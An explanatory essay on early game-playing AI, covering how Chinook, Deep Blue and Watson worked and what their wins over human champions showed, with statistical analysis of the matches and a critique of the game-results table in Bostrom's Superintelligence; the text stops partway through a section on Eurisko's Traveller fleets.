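# Chinook, Deep Blue and Watson: what the early victories of game-playing AI showed

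## How did Chinook and Deep Blue beat the champions of checkers and chess?

Chinook, a computer program from the University of Alberta, became man-machine world champion of checkers in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two former champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011.

Chinook and Deep Blue both looked ahead through millions of possible continuations and scored the position at the end of each. Watson had to answer questions in English, which is a different kind of problem.

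### Searching a game tree

In checkers and chess, both players see the whole board and there is no element of chance, so a fast enough computer could find the best move by following every line of play to its end. The possible sequences of moves from a position form its game tree, which branches at every ply (one move by one player). If each position offers *b* moves, a search *d* ply deep reaches about *b^d* positions.

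Chinook's programmers estimated the size of the checkers game tree using deliberately generous assumptions: a player always has eight moves to choose from when there is nothing to capture, and a game lasts 70 ply. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the 23 captures that remove all but one of the 24 pieces leave no choice. The other 47 ply give a tree of 8^47 positions, or about 3 × 10^42.

To choose a move, the program assumes that each side will play its best move. It scores the positions at the far end of the tree and passes the scores back toward the root, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work by skipping moves that cannot change the choice. Suppose the program has established that move A secures at least a draw, and then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to move B. It can drop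 B without examining any other reply, since B is already worse than A. If the search always tries the best moves first, the exponent is halved, and 8^47 becomes 8^23.5, or roughly 10^21. Even then, the search would have taken more than a lifetime on the computers of 2007.

A playing program stops its search early and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further. A crude one for chess adds up the values of the pieces, and a better one also scores king safety and pawn structure. The program can still miss important moves just past the point where it stopped.

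### Chinook against Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, started the Chinook project in 1989. The player to beat was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had dominated checkers since the 1950s. In the obituary *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, two of them to Chinook.

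The obituary also describes a game that showed the limits of search. In a 1990 exhibition game, Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move on the board, and Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook's search showed an advantage for Chinook at the time. Some moves later it showed an even position, then a disadvantage, and finally the team resigned. Schaeffer estimated that Chinook would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost.

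The version of Chinook that played Tinsley in 1992 searched at least 19 ply on average, and deeper along lines that looked critical. In 1994, a faster machine with 16 processors added two ply or more. By then, searching deeper helped little, and the team put much of their effort into the program's knowledge. The evaluation function was a weighted sum of about two dozen features of a position. The programmers set the weights by hand, which worked better than the automatic methods they had tried, including neural networks and genetic algorithms. A large share of the program's serious misjudgments came from one trick, in which a player gives up a piece and then jumps two. The team computed in advance whether the trick works in each of eight million abstract patterns, and Chinook looked up the answer before relying on a score. This table and a few added rules removed about three quarters of the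 serious errors.

Openings had been Chinook's weak spot in 1992. The team obtained a large collection of opening moves from another programmer, Martin Bryant, and had Chinook check every position in it. The check took months and corrected several hundred human judgments. The program also flagged more than 2,000 possible surprises for Tinsley, and people reviewed them and kept fewer than 100 for further study.

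Chinook's endgame databases, which did not rely on human judgment, stored the exact result of every position with few pieces left. In 1994 they held 148 billion positions, covering all those with up to seven pieces and those with four pieces against four. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the board empties quickly and Chinook's searches reached positions in the databases early in the game. In most games Chinook could determine the final result within the first ten moves, and it was usually a draw. From then on, the program looked for the drawing moves that gave a human opponent the most chances to make a mistake.

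Tinsley won the 1992 match in London, with four wins to Chinook's two and 33 draws. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Chinook forfeited one of those games because of computer glitches, and the forfeit put Tinsley 3–2 ahead with two games left; Schaeffer then set the program to play for a win, and it lost again. Tinsley and Chinook began their rematch in Boston in August 1994. After six draws Tinsley withdrew, citing ill health, and Chinook took the title. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following week.

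A forfeit is weak evidence that Chinook was the better player, but some less famous results are stronger evidence. In April 1994 the team had played a test match against Derek Oldbury, who held the official human title after Tinsley gave it up. Chinook won three games and drew nine, and both sides agreed to keep the games and the score secret until Tinsley had played. Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player, replaced Tinsley in Boston and drew a 20-game match with Chinook, with one win each. Chinook won the return match in January 1995 with one win and 31 draws.

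One decisive game in 32 is weak evidence, but across 1994 and 1995 Chinook lost only one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and rival programs. By then it was very probably better than every human player except Tinsley. He died in April 1995 without having lost a match to it, and Chinook's own team did not consider it settled which was stronger.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

In 2007 Schaeffer and seven colleagues announced a proof that checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly.

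Chinook's developers worked on checkers from both the start and the end of the game. To work backward from the end, a computer first stores every one-piece position as a win for the piece's owner. It can then work out the result of every two-piece position by following the moves until they reach a one-piece position or repeat. It does the same for three pieces, then four, and so on. By 2005 the stored results covered every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all.

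Meanwhile, a forward search worked from the starting position toward the tables. To prove that Black can avoid losing, it needed to find only one adequate move for Black at each turn, while checking all of White's replies. The same holds with the colors reversed. Because of this and the rule that captures are forced, the results of only 19 of roughly 300 opening sequences were needed to settle the starting position. The forward search took about 10^14 steps, in a game with 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist at Maastricht University who had seen the details, told Scientific American that the result was "close to 100 percent" certain.

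Checkers is now "weakly solved", which means that perfect play is proven to end in a draw and a known strategy secures that draw from the starting position. Perfect play from every position is still not known, because most positions with more than ten pieces have no proven value. If the opponent blunders, the strategy still guarantees a draw but may not show how to win. Tournament players also choose the first three moves of each game by lot, to avoid dull openings, and the proof does not cover many of the resulting positions. A table with the exact value of every position would need 5 × 10^20 entries, far too many to store in 2007.

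No human can beat a program that follows the proof, but the proof doesn't show how the 1994 version of Chinook would have done in the rest of its match with Tinsley.

### Deep Blue's chips and search

Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, so tables could play only a small part. IBM turned to special hardware. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built, in which 30 linked processors controlled 480 chess chips. One processor searched the top of the game tree and passed the resulting positions to the other 29. These searched a few levels further and passed positions to the chips, which searched the last four or five ply and then followed captures and checks until the position was quiet. In searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second.

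The chips also contained the evaluation function. In ordinary software, every extra piece of chess knowledge slows the search, so programmers have to limit how much they include. Deep Blue's circuits took the same time to evaluate a position however much knowledge they contained, so the team designed them to recognize about 8,000 features, each with its own value. However, the team could not add features once the chips were made.

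A rook is strong on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way, and Deep Blue's formula gave it extra value there. The formula also gave a rook about half of that extra value when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon clear the file. Campbell and colleagues say that this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

In three minutes Deep Blue searched every line to about 12 ply on average. Strong players look much further ahead when the moves are forced, and one of the team's earlier machines had lost a correspondence game to a human who did so. The team therefore made Deep Blue search some lines deeper than others. Whenever one move was clearly better than all the alternatives, the program credited the side to move with a fraction of a ply. A single forced move did not extend the search, but when a run of them took a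 side's credit past two ply, the program used the surplus to search that line deeper. Tracking each player's credit separately stopped the search from growing without limit. These extensions typically reduced the depth of the rest of the search by two ply, but the team estimated that some forcing lines reached 40 ply.

Endgame tables mattered little in the match. Deep Blue had about 4,000 opening positions that grandmasters had prepared by hand. Beyond those, it favored moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games.

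### The matches with Kasparov

An earlier version of Deep Blue, with 216 chips, played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. For the rematch, IBM's team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of their time on the evaluation function. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin tested it and found its faults.

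The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. The next three games were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth in 19 moves to take the match 3.5–2.5.

In the second game, Deep Blue exchanged a pawn and placed a bishop where it stifled Kasparov's counterplay. Most programs of the day would have gone after pawns with the queen instead. Kasparov resigned some moves later, in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw. He could not understand how a machine capable of the bishop move had also allowed the draw, and he publicly suggested that a human had intervened.

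Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, written soon after the match, explain both moves by depth of search. Deep Blue's score for the queen move fell as it searched, and it spent about 15 minutes deciding instead of the usual three. This fits its time rule, which allowed extra time when the best move's score dropped. Deep Blue could search deep enough to see the consequences of the bishop move, but the drawing line was a few ply too long. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, tested the position on three leading chess programs of his own time, and all of them began with the same pawn exchange. A computer can evidently find the plan without help, but checking whether Deep Blue did so during the game requires its logs. Benjamin, who was not a neutral party, wrote in a reader comment under the article that IBM gave him copies of the logs in 1997 and later put them on its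 website.

According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM replied that people had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. IBM also denied having adapted the program to Kasparov's style. That denial looks too strong. Campbell and colleagues write that they added some of the new features to address problems seen in the 1996 games, and that they prepared openings most thoroughly in the lines they expected from him, although none of that preparation came up. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format as "machine and humans, versus a human". That description is fair enough, but what it describes does not amount to cheating, and nobody has produced evidence of cheating. IBM hurt its own case by refusing a rematch, dismantling the machine and releasing the logs late.

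### What six games can prove

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 58 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points.

The margin of error is several times larger than Deep Blue's 58-point rating lead. Two wins, three draws and a loss give a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the 95 percent range for the score is roughly 31 to 86 percent. Deep Blue could therefore have been anywhere from 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. This method is crude with so few games, but a simpler calculation also suggests that the result could have been luck. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of scoring 3.5 or more in a six-game match. With results this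 scattered, it would take about 65 games to show that a 58-point lead was not luck.

The match showed for the first time that a machine could compete with the world champion and win, but it left open which of them was stronger. A known mistake on Kasparov's seventh move decided the last game. Schaeffer and Plaat think that he mixed up the order of his moves, while according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he was gambling that the machine would not find the right answer. Asked whether a computer was now better than the best human, Schaeffer and Plaat answered "No, at least not yet". They thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, and they pointed out that Deep Blue had not faced the other top grandmasters, whom it never went on to play.

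### When chess programs became clearly superhuman

Champions later played programs that ran on far more ordinary computers. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik led Deep Fritz 3–1 after four games, then lost the next two. The match ended 4–4, according to ChessBase, the company that sells Fritz. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in early 2003, according to *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) from FIDE, the international chess federation.

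Kramnik, by then the reigning world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006 and lost 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). He won no games, and in one of his two losses he overlooked a checkmate on the next move. By the same arithmetic as before, even this score does not quite rule out equal strength. But The Washington Times (2006) was already writing of the machines' "clear edge", and Engadget, citing The New York Times, quoted Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who had helped to organize the match, as saying, "The science is done." The results best fit rough parity in 2002 and 2003 and a clear lead for the programs from about 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory.

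Nobody now disputes that chess programs are stronger than the best human players. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other. Magnus Carlsen led the human list that month with 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The two ratings are not on the same scale, because Stockfish's comes from fast chess against other programs and Carlsen's from slow chess against people. If they were, the gap of 952 points would mean that Stockfish would be expected to score 99.6 percent of the points against Carlsen. Even the same program can have different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list for chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on another.

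Handicap games compare humans and programs directly. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second among human players, lost a blitz match 14–2 to the program Leela Chess Zero when it started each game without a knight, and another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. At a tournament in Jerusalem, no human who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97 percent by Stockfish's measure, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

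Thinking time makes a large difference at these odds. The grandmaster Awonder Liang, playing with an extra knight, lost six and drew four of ten games at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of the match's other four games, according to the scores in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

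## How did Watson win at Jeopardy!, and what did the win measure?

Jeopardy! is an American television quiz in which three contestants compete to answer clues. Each board has 30 clues, five in each of six categories, and each clue has a dollar value. After the host reads a clue aloud, a light comes on, and the first contestant to press a buzzer gets to answer. Pressing before the light comes on locks a contestant out for half a second. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score. A wrong answer subtracts it and lets the others try, so contestants often do better to stay silent when unsure.

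Betting matters too. Each game has three hidden "Daily Doubles", and whoever picks one must answer it alone, for a stake of their choice. The game ends with a single clue, Final Jeopardy, and all three contestants bet on it after seeing only its category.

### From a clue to an answer

A chess program can list every legal move and use the rules to tell who has won a finished game, but a Jeopardy! program has neither a list of possible answers nor rules for telling which answer is right. For example, the answer to the "Rhyme Time" clue "It's where Pele stores his ball" is "soccer locker". Some clues also leave out the fact that links them to the answer. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project at IBM, gives the example of a clue about a man who told reporters, after the discovery of George Mallory's body, that he still thought he was first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, but the clue does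 not mention Mount Everest.

Watson had to work mostly from ordinary text because a database of facts would not have been enough. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) found 2,500 types of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues, and Watson could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2 percent of clues. Watson had no internet connection during play, so IBM stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works in advance.

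IBM called the question-answering system DeepQA. One of the paper's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Richard Nixon. DeepQA first analyzes the clue's grammar and looks for the part that the answer would replace, which here is "he". That word shows only that the answer is a man. The system then runs several searches on its stored text and takes possible answers from the results, such as the titles of documents and the names in them. It collects several hundred, because a right answer that is missing at this stage cannot be chosen later. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick check then cuts the list to about 100.

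Next, DeepQA gathers evidence for each remaining candidate by repeating the search with the candidate's name added. For Nixon, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs assess this evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, and another looks for long stretches that match. Both score Ford about as highly as Nixon, because the sentence contains both names. A third compares the grammar and scores Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who was pardoned, and in the sentence that is Nixon.

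Other programs check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. The date check ruled out Thoreau, who lived in the 19th century.

Finally, DeepQA merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and ranks the candidates. A statistical model trained on past clues and their answers weights the scores and estimates the probability that the top answer is right. Watson tried to buzz only if this probability exceeded a threshold. Ferrucci said in a talk that the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind (Gianchandani, 2011, *Watson's Lead Developer*). The whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM divided the work among more than 2,800 processor cores, which cut the average to three seconds.

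Watson also needed to decide how much to bet. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe the method. Suppose that Watson has a score of *S* and will answer a Daily Double correctly with probability *p*. If *V*(*S*) is its chance of winning the game from a score of *S*, a bet of *x* gives it a winning chance of

*p* × *V*(*S* + *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(*S* − *x*).

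The team trained a neural network to estimate *V* over millions of simulated games. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, which put *p* at 75 percent. The formula gave a best bet of about $9,300, and an allowance for risk reduced it to $6,700.

### Precision and the share of clues attempted

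Ferrucci and colleagues measured the percentage of clues that a system chose to answer and its precision, the percentage of those answers that were right. A system with a higher confidence threshold answers fewer clues but should get a larger share of them right. How much this helps depends on how good its confidence estimates are. A system that can answer 40 percent of all clues correctly could attempt half the clues with 80 percent precision if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. But if its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, its precision would stay at 40 percent however few clues it attempted.

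IBM's earlier question-answering system, one of the best in research competitions, got 13 percent of clues right when it attempted them all. On the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, it got 47 percent right. By the end of 2008, Watson could attempt 70 percent of clues and get 70 percent of those right. By 2010, it got about 85 percent right when it attempted the same share. The winners of nearly 2,000 past games had typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent of the clues on average and got 92 percent of those right.

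This comparison overstates Watson's relative performance because the human figures include only clues on which the winner was first to the buzzer, while IBM tested Watson without opponents. Tesauro and colleagues fitted a simulation to the records of real games to estimate the share of clues that human players try to answer, whether or not they win the buzzer. Multiplying that share by precision gives the percentage of all clues that a player would get right without competition.

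| Player | Clues attempted | Precision | Right answers as a share of all clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| The 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| The ten best players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78% |

Even if Watson had attempted every clue in 2010, it would have answered only a little over two thirds correctly. It was better than an average contestant at answering clues but clearly worse than the ten best, by about ten percentage points. The human figures are estimates, and Watson improved again before the televised match. But a gap that large would have been hard to close in a few months, and Ferrucci and colleagues wrote in 2010 that progress was already slowing.

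### The match against Jennings and Rutter

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, another record-setting champion, at IBM's research laboratory in January 2011. The two-game match aired over three evenings in February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011), Watson won the first game with $35,734 to Rutter's $10,400 and Jennings's $4,800. Jennings led Watson by $15,000 to $6,273 at one point in the second game, as HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011) reports, but Watson came back to win. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

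Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city by its two biggest airports, one named after a hero of the Second World War and the other after a battle in it. The right answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto and lost its small bet of $947. Gianchandani reports that its confidence was 14 percent for Toronto, 11 percent for Chicago and 10 percent for Omaha. Watson would not have buzzed with such low confidence, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer.

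Even a contestant who knew nothing about airports would have named an American city. IBM's team had tried strictly restricting Watson's answers to the category, but this caused other errors. For example, when they required answers about months to be one of the usual twelve, Watson missed a clue about Ramadan. So they treated the category as one piece of evidence among many.

Ferrucci and colleagues pointed out before the match that two games can't show much about who is better, especially when a few large bets can decide them. The practice games are better evidence. Tesauro and colleagues report that Watson won 47 of 73 games against fairly ordinary former contestants. In late 2010 an improved version won 39 of 55 games (71 percent) against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. Three equal players would each win about a third of their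 games, so luck can't plausibly explain that record. Individual players could still beat Watson. The practice opponent who wrote McKinsey's *Changing the game* won all three of his games.

### How much the buzzer mattered

According to the same opponent, IBM and the show's owners argued for months about the details of the match, including whether Watson would have to press the buzzer with a mechanical hand. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* explains that Watson received each clue as a text file as it appeared on the screen. An electronic signal told Watson when the buzzers were live, and a robotic finger then pressed the button. The human players had to react to a light, or anticipate it and risk a lockout. IBM maintained that this arrangement was fair. In CBS News' *Watson Has Unfair Computer Advantage on "Jeopardy"*, a former contestant put Watson's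 response time at a hundredth of a second and called the advantage unfair.

Jennings considered the games "scrupulously fair", according to Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson Edges Harvard Students in Jeopardy Quiz*. But he wrote that without its edge on the buzzer, Watson "isn't yet good enough to beat top human players". HPCwire notes that he and Rutter sometimes beat Watson to the buzzer when it had the right answer. In the second broadcast, however, Watson buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues.

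IBM's estimates support Jennings. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that if Watson and two of the ten best players all tried to buzz, Watson would be first about 70 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were equally fast. Suppose that Watson attempts 70 percent of clues, as it did in 2010, and that each human attempts 85.5 percent, independently of the others. Watson would then answer first on about half of all clues. If all three were equally fast, Watson would answer first on 27 percent and each human on 36 percent. The humans would also be right more often than Watson.

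Speed on the buzzer is a legitimate part of Jeopardy!, and human champions need it too, but it isn't the ability that made Watson interesting. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures, video or sound, or that needed a special explanation from the host.

Watson was much better than people at betting. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that on the last Daily Double of a game, human contestants gave up 2.9 to 4 percentage points of their chance of winning, mostly by betting too little, while Watson gave up about 0.25 points on average. These figures come from IBM's own simulator, but it had predicted the results of the practice games well.

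The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called Watson superhuman, meaning better than the best human players. That was probably true of its overall play in a game without picture or sound clues. Watson was better than the best humans at betting and using the buzzer, but probably not at answering clues.

### Watson in medicine

After the match, IBM developed health products under the Watson name. At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, a team tried to build a system that would recommend treatments based on patients' records and the research literature. The hospital gave up after spending more than three years and $60 million on it, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT that appeared in Scientific American. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, errors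 and shorthand in medical records and lacked data on enough patients to find useful patterns. An audit also found violations of the hospital's purchasing rules.

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and told STAT that this product was separate from Chin's project. Its recommendations came from the hospital's doctors, who taught the system which treatments they preferred for patients with particular characteristics. The software searched the literature only for articles to accompany the advice. It agreed with local doctors about 33 percent of the time in a Danish study, and up to 96 percent of the time for some cancers in other countries. IBM said that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before its release, but STAT found no independent study of whether it worked.

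IBM later discontinued Watson for Oncology, according to Advisory Board (2021). MM+M reported that the health business as a whole brought in nearly $1 billion but made no profit. IBM sold it in 2022.

These products don't reliably show how well the quiz system's abilities transferred. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, Watson research director Eric Brown described Watson as a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for each product. Watson for Oncology did not produce its recommendations the way DeepQA produced its answers, so its failure is weak evidence about DeepQA.

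IBM's researchers tested more directly whether the system could handle other kinds of questions. In 2010 they gave DeepQA factual questions from a research competition, which were simpler in form than Jeopardy! clues. Ferrucci and colleagues report that it answered 51 percent correctly without adaptation, and 67 percent after the team added components for the task and retrained it. Medical cases were harder. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) reports that a version of Watson adapted for medicine correctly answered 42 percent of 500 multiple-choice questions about patients, compared with 31 percent for a simple text search and about 20 percent for guessing. A new system that broke each case into smaller questions for Watson, then combined the answers, reached 48 percent.

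The researchers' explanation is that a single document usually contains the answer to a Jeopardy! clue, while a diagnosis often requires combining facts from several. Watson was therefore close to narrow AI, which performs well in one domain but cannot transfer its skill to others. Its methods did carry over to similar questions, but only with more engineering and training.

IBM's chief medical scientist pointed out in *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012) that training also requires examples with known answers. Jeopardy! had decades of them. STAT's reporters watched three cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering try to decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence to go on and no known correct answer.

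## What does Bostrom's table of game results claim, and is it right?

In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that might come to surpass people at nearly every mental task, Bostrom (2014) rated the best computer players of twelve games. He called seven of them superhuman, and an eighth superhuman only in collaboration with a human. He gave lower ratings to the programs for crosswords, bridge, poker and Go.

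| Game | Rating in 2014 | Position since then |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Superhuman | Still superhuman |
| Backgammon | Superhuman | Still superhuman |
| Traveller TCS | Superhuman in collaboration with a human | Rests on two tournaments in the 1980s |
| Othello | Superhuman | Still superhuman |
| Chess | Superhuman | Far ahead of every human |
| Crosswords | Expert level | A program topped the main American tournament in 2021 |
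| Scrabble | Superhuman | Still superhuman |
| Bridge | Equal to the best | Ahead of champions in a 2022 test of card play without bidding |
| Jeopardy! | Superhuman | Rests on Watson's games |
| Poker | Slightly below the best at full tables, superhuman in some variants | Superhuman with two players (2017) and six (2019) |
| FreeCell (a solitaire card game) | Superhuman | Still superhuman |
| Go | Very strong amateur | Superhuman in ordinary play, but with known blind spots |

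### The argument around the table

The table supports Bostrom's claim that AI already outperformed human intelligence in many domains. The chapter also lists uses of AI such as route-finding, speech recognition and spam filtering, but mostly to show that AI was useful, not that it was better than people. Bostrom explains in an endnote that he gives games so much space because they offer some of the clearest comparisons between humans and machines. That is a sensible reason, but games are easy to score because their rules are fixed and a program can usually tell who has won, and these features also make games easier for machines.

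Bostrom then argues that these achievements fail to impress people because their standards keep adapting to progress. In the late 1950s, several experts thought a successful chess machine would reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Few people think so now, and Bostrom sympathizes with the computer scientist John McCarthy, who complained that people stop calling something AI once it works.

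However, he calls chess a "lesser triumph" than many had imagined. Alpha-beta search and an evaluation function written for chess were enough to reach grandmaster strength, given fast processors and good tables of openings and endgames. It had seemed reasonable to expect that a program that strong would need to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly and perhaps model its opponent's thinking. In an endnote he quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of a machine with greater-than-human intelligence. A program built from search and a chess evaluation function can only play chess, so anyone who thinks less of chess programs after learning how they work has a good reason.

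In *Playing for More than the Win*, Epstein makes the related criticism that the drive for skilled behavior can lead games researchers to ignore significant aspects of intelligence, and so to build systems that are less useful to society.

In an endnote, Bostrom qualifies the statement that a chess program can do nothing else. He expected many of the underlying algorithms to work for other games too, especially once programs could learn their evaluation functions from simulated games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, confirmed this in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each.

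The success of a simple algorithm at chess also led Bostrom to suggest that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might have a simple algorithm too. The best existing method may be complicated only because nobody has found a simpler one. His example is astronomy, where Ptolemy's Earth-centered system grew more elaborate for over a thousand years before Copernicus replaced it.

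Bostrom presents this as speculation, and chess gives it little support. Most reasoning outside games like chess, including answering Jeopardy! clues, lacks the list of legal moves and the clear test of success that make search work in chess. Even in chess, "simple" fits Deep Blue's search better than the whole system, which also had thousands of built-in features and openings prepared by hand.

### Errors in the table

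Bostrom writes that Chinook beat the reigning human champion in 1994, but Tinsley withdrew because of illness and no longer held the official human title. The table also gives 2002 as the year in which Schaeffer's team solved checkers. The correct year is 2007. The endnote to this entry cites the 2007 paper, and the revised edition of *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer's book about the project, ends its account in that year. The entry also mentions the completed endgame database, which dates from 2005, and describes a program that always makes the best possible move. That description overstates the result, because checkers is only weakly solved.

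The table also dates Watson's victory to 2010, but the match took place in 2011. In the chess entry, Bostrom follows Deep Blue's 1997 victory with a remark by Kasparov about glimpses of true intelligence and creativity in the computer's moves. But the endnote cites an article that Kasparov published in 1996, so he can't have been talking about the 1997 match.

None of these mistakes affects the argument, which requires only that programs had overtaken the best people in a reasonable number of games. By 2014 they had done so in several besides checkers and chess. In 1997 the Othello program Logistello won all six games against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by a total of 264 discs to 120. In 1998 the Scrabble program Maven beat a team of the world champion and the runner-up by six games to three. Later that year it beat Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America, by nine games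 to five.

Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one in 1979, but, as Bostrom notes, it was lucky with the dice. Berliner analyzed the games and found that the program had failed to make the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made almost no technical errors. In 1998 a much stronger program, TD-Gammon, still lost to the world champion, though by only eight points over 100 games. Bostrom's "superhuman" rating for backgammon rests on later programs.

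### Was bridge software equal to the best players?

Bostrom writes that bridge programs were as good as the best humans by 2005, and his endnote cites only Wikipedia. Bridge is a card game for two partnerships. The players first bid for the right to choose the trump suit, then play out the hand. Their bids also tell their partners something about their cards.

The best-documented results from before 2005 are those of GIB, a bridge program by Matthew Ginsberg. To choose a card, GIB generated about 50 possible arrangements of the hidden cards and picked the play with the best average result. In 1998 it lost narrowly to two world champions in a match of only 14 hands. That year it also finished 12th among 35 leading players in a contest of card play, with 11,210 points to the winner's 16,850. GIB lost about 6,000 points because it could not interpret the bidding.

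MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), a set of course slides, shared Bostrom's high opinion of GIB and ranked it among the top players in the world. But GIB's 12th place came in a contest of card play, which doesn't show parity in the whole game. The annual championship for bridge programs doesn't show how they compare with people, because the programs play only each other.

Stronger evidence came in 2022, when NooK, a program by the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in Paris. NooK and the champions played the same hands against the same computer opponents, and NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets. But the organizers left out the bidding, so the test did not show that programs had caught up in the full game. Bostrom's rating was probably too generous in 2014.

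### Eurisko's fleets

The table's oddest entry is Traveller TCS, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program he entered, Douglas Lenat explains that the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 features, many with roughly ten options, which allowed about 10^50 possible ships. Most battles involved little tactical skill, and the better-designed fleet usually won.

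Lenat typed 146 concepts from the game into Eurisko and gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. The program altered the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. It compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules, which guided the next changes. One rule was to choose values that were nearly extreme. Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, just under the limit of 100, most of them heavily armored and carrying many small weapons.

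Eurisko also benefited from accidents. In one simulation, the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko began including such a ship in its fleets, because a fleet that still has one cannot be completely defeated. It then found an otherwise useless design that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat.

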